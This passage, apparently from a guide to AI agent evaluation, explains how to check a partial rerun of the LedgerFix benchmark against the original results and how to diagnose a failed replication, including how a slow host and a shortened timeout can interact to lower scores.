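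A partial rerun is often good enough. A team could pick 30 LedgerFix tasks at random and run each twice, for a tenth of the original cost. If it compares the results with the original ones for the same 30 tasks, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.06/5 + 0.06/2) / 30) = 0.037

so a gap of more than about seven points would be a sign of trouble. This works only because the original report gives the result for each task.

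### Diagnosing a failed replication

Suppose a second team repeats the whole of LedgerFix, with five runs of each task, and gets 51% where the first team got 60%. It can look for the cause in this order, starting with the cheap checks:

1. **Compare the gap with chance.** Nine points is far more than the 2.8 that run-to-run noise would explain.
2. **Regrade the first team's saved work with the second team's grader.** If the score is still 60%, the grader is not to blame.
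3. **Compare the results task by task.** If a few tasks account for most of the loss, suspect the environment and run their reference solutions. If the loss is spread out, the model, prompt or limits are likelier causes. Count the timeouts, errors and unfinished responses in both sets of logs.
4. **Compare the exact text of the first request.** A missing instruction or a different template will show up immediately.
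5. **Change one factor at a time.** Keep everything else fixed, and start with the factor that the earlier checks point to.

The last step has a trap. Say the second team used a slower host and, because it was working from a summary that left out the timeout, allowed one hour instead of three. The four combinations might score as follows:

| | Three-hour timeout | One-hour timeout |
|---|---|---|
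| Fast host | 60% | 58% |
| Slow host | 59% | 51% |

If the team starts from the original set-up, switching to the slow host lowers the score by one point and shortening the timeout lowers it by two. Either drop could be chance, and together they explain only three of the nine points. If the team starts from its own set-up, restoring the fast host raises the score by seven points and restoring the timeout raises it by eight. Agents can cope with a slow host if they have time to spare, or with a short timeout if the model is fast, but the two together lower the score by nine points. It is therefore worth testing each factor from both set-ups before ruling it out.

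If the original model no longer exists, the two teams can run both protocols on an open-weight model that both can obtain. If the scores again differ by about nine points, the protocols probably explain the gap. If the scores match, the original model is the most likely cause, although the open-weight model might not be sensitive to the same settings.

The second team should also write to the first, unless, like Angermeir and colleagues, it is testing whether the published report is enough by itself. Asking about the timeout could have saved several thousand dollars of reruns. The first team should then add the timeout to its summary.
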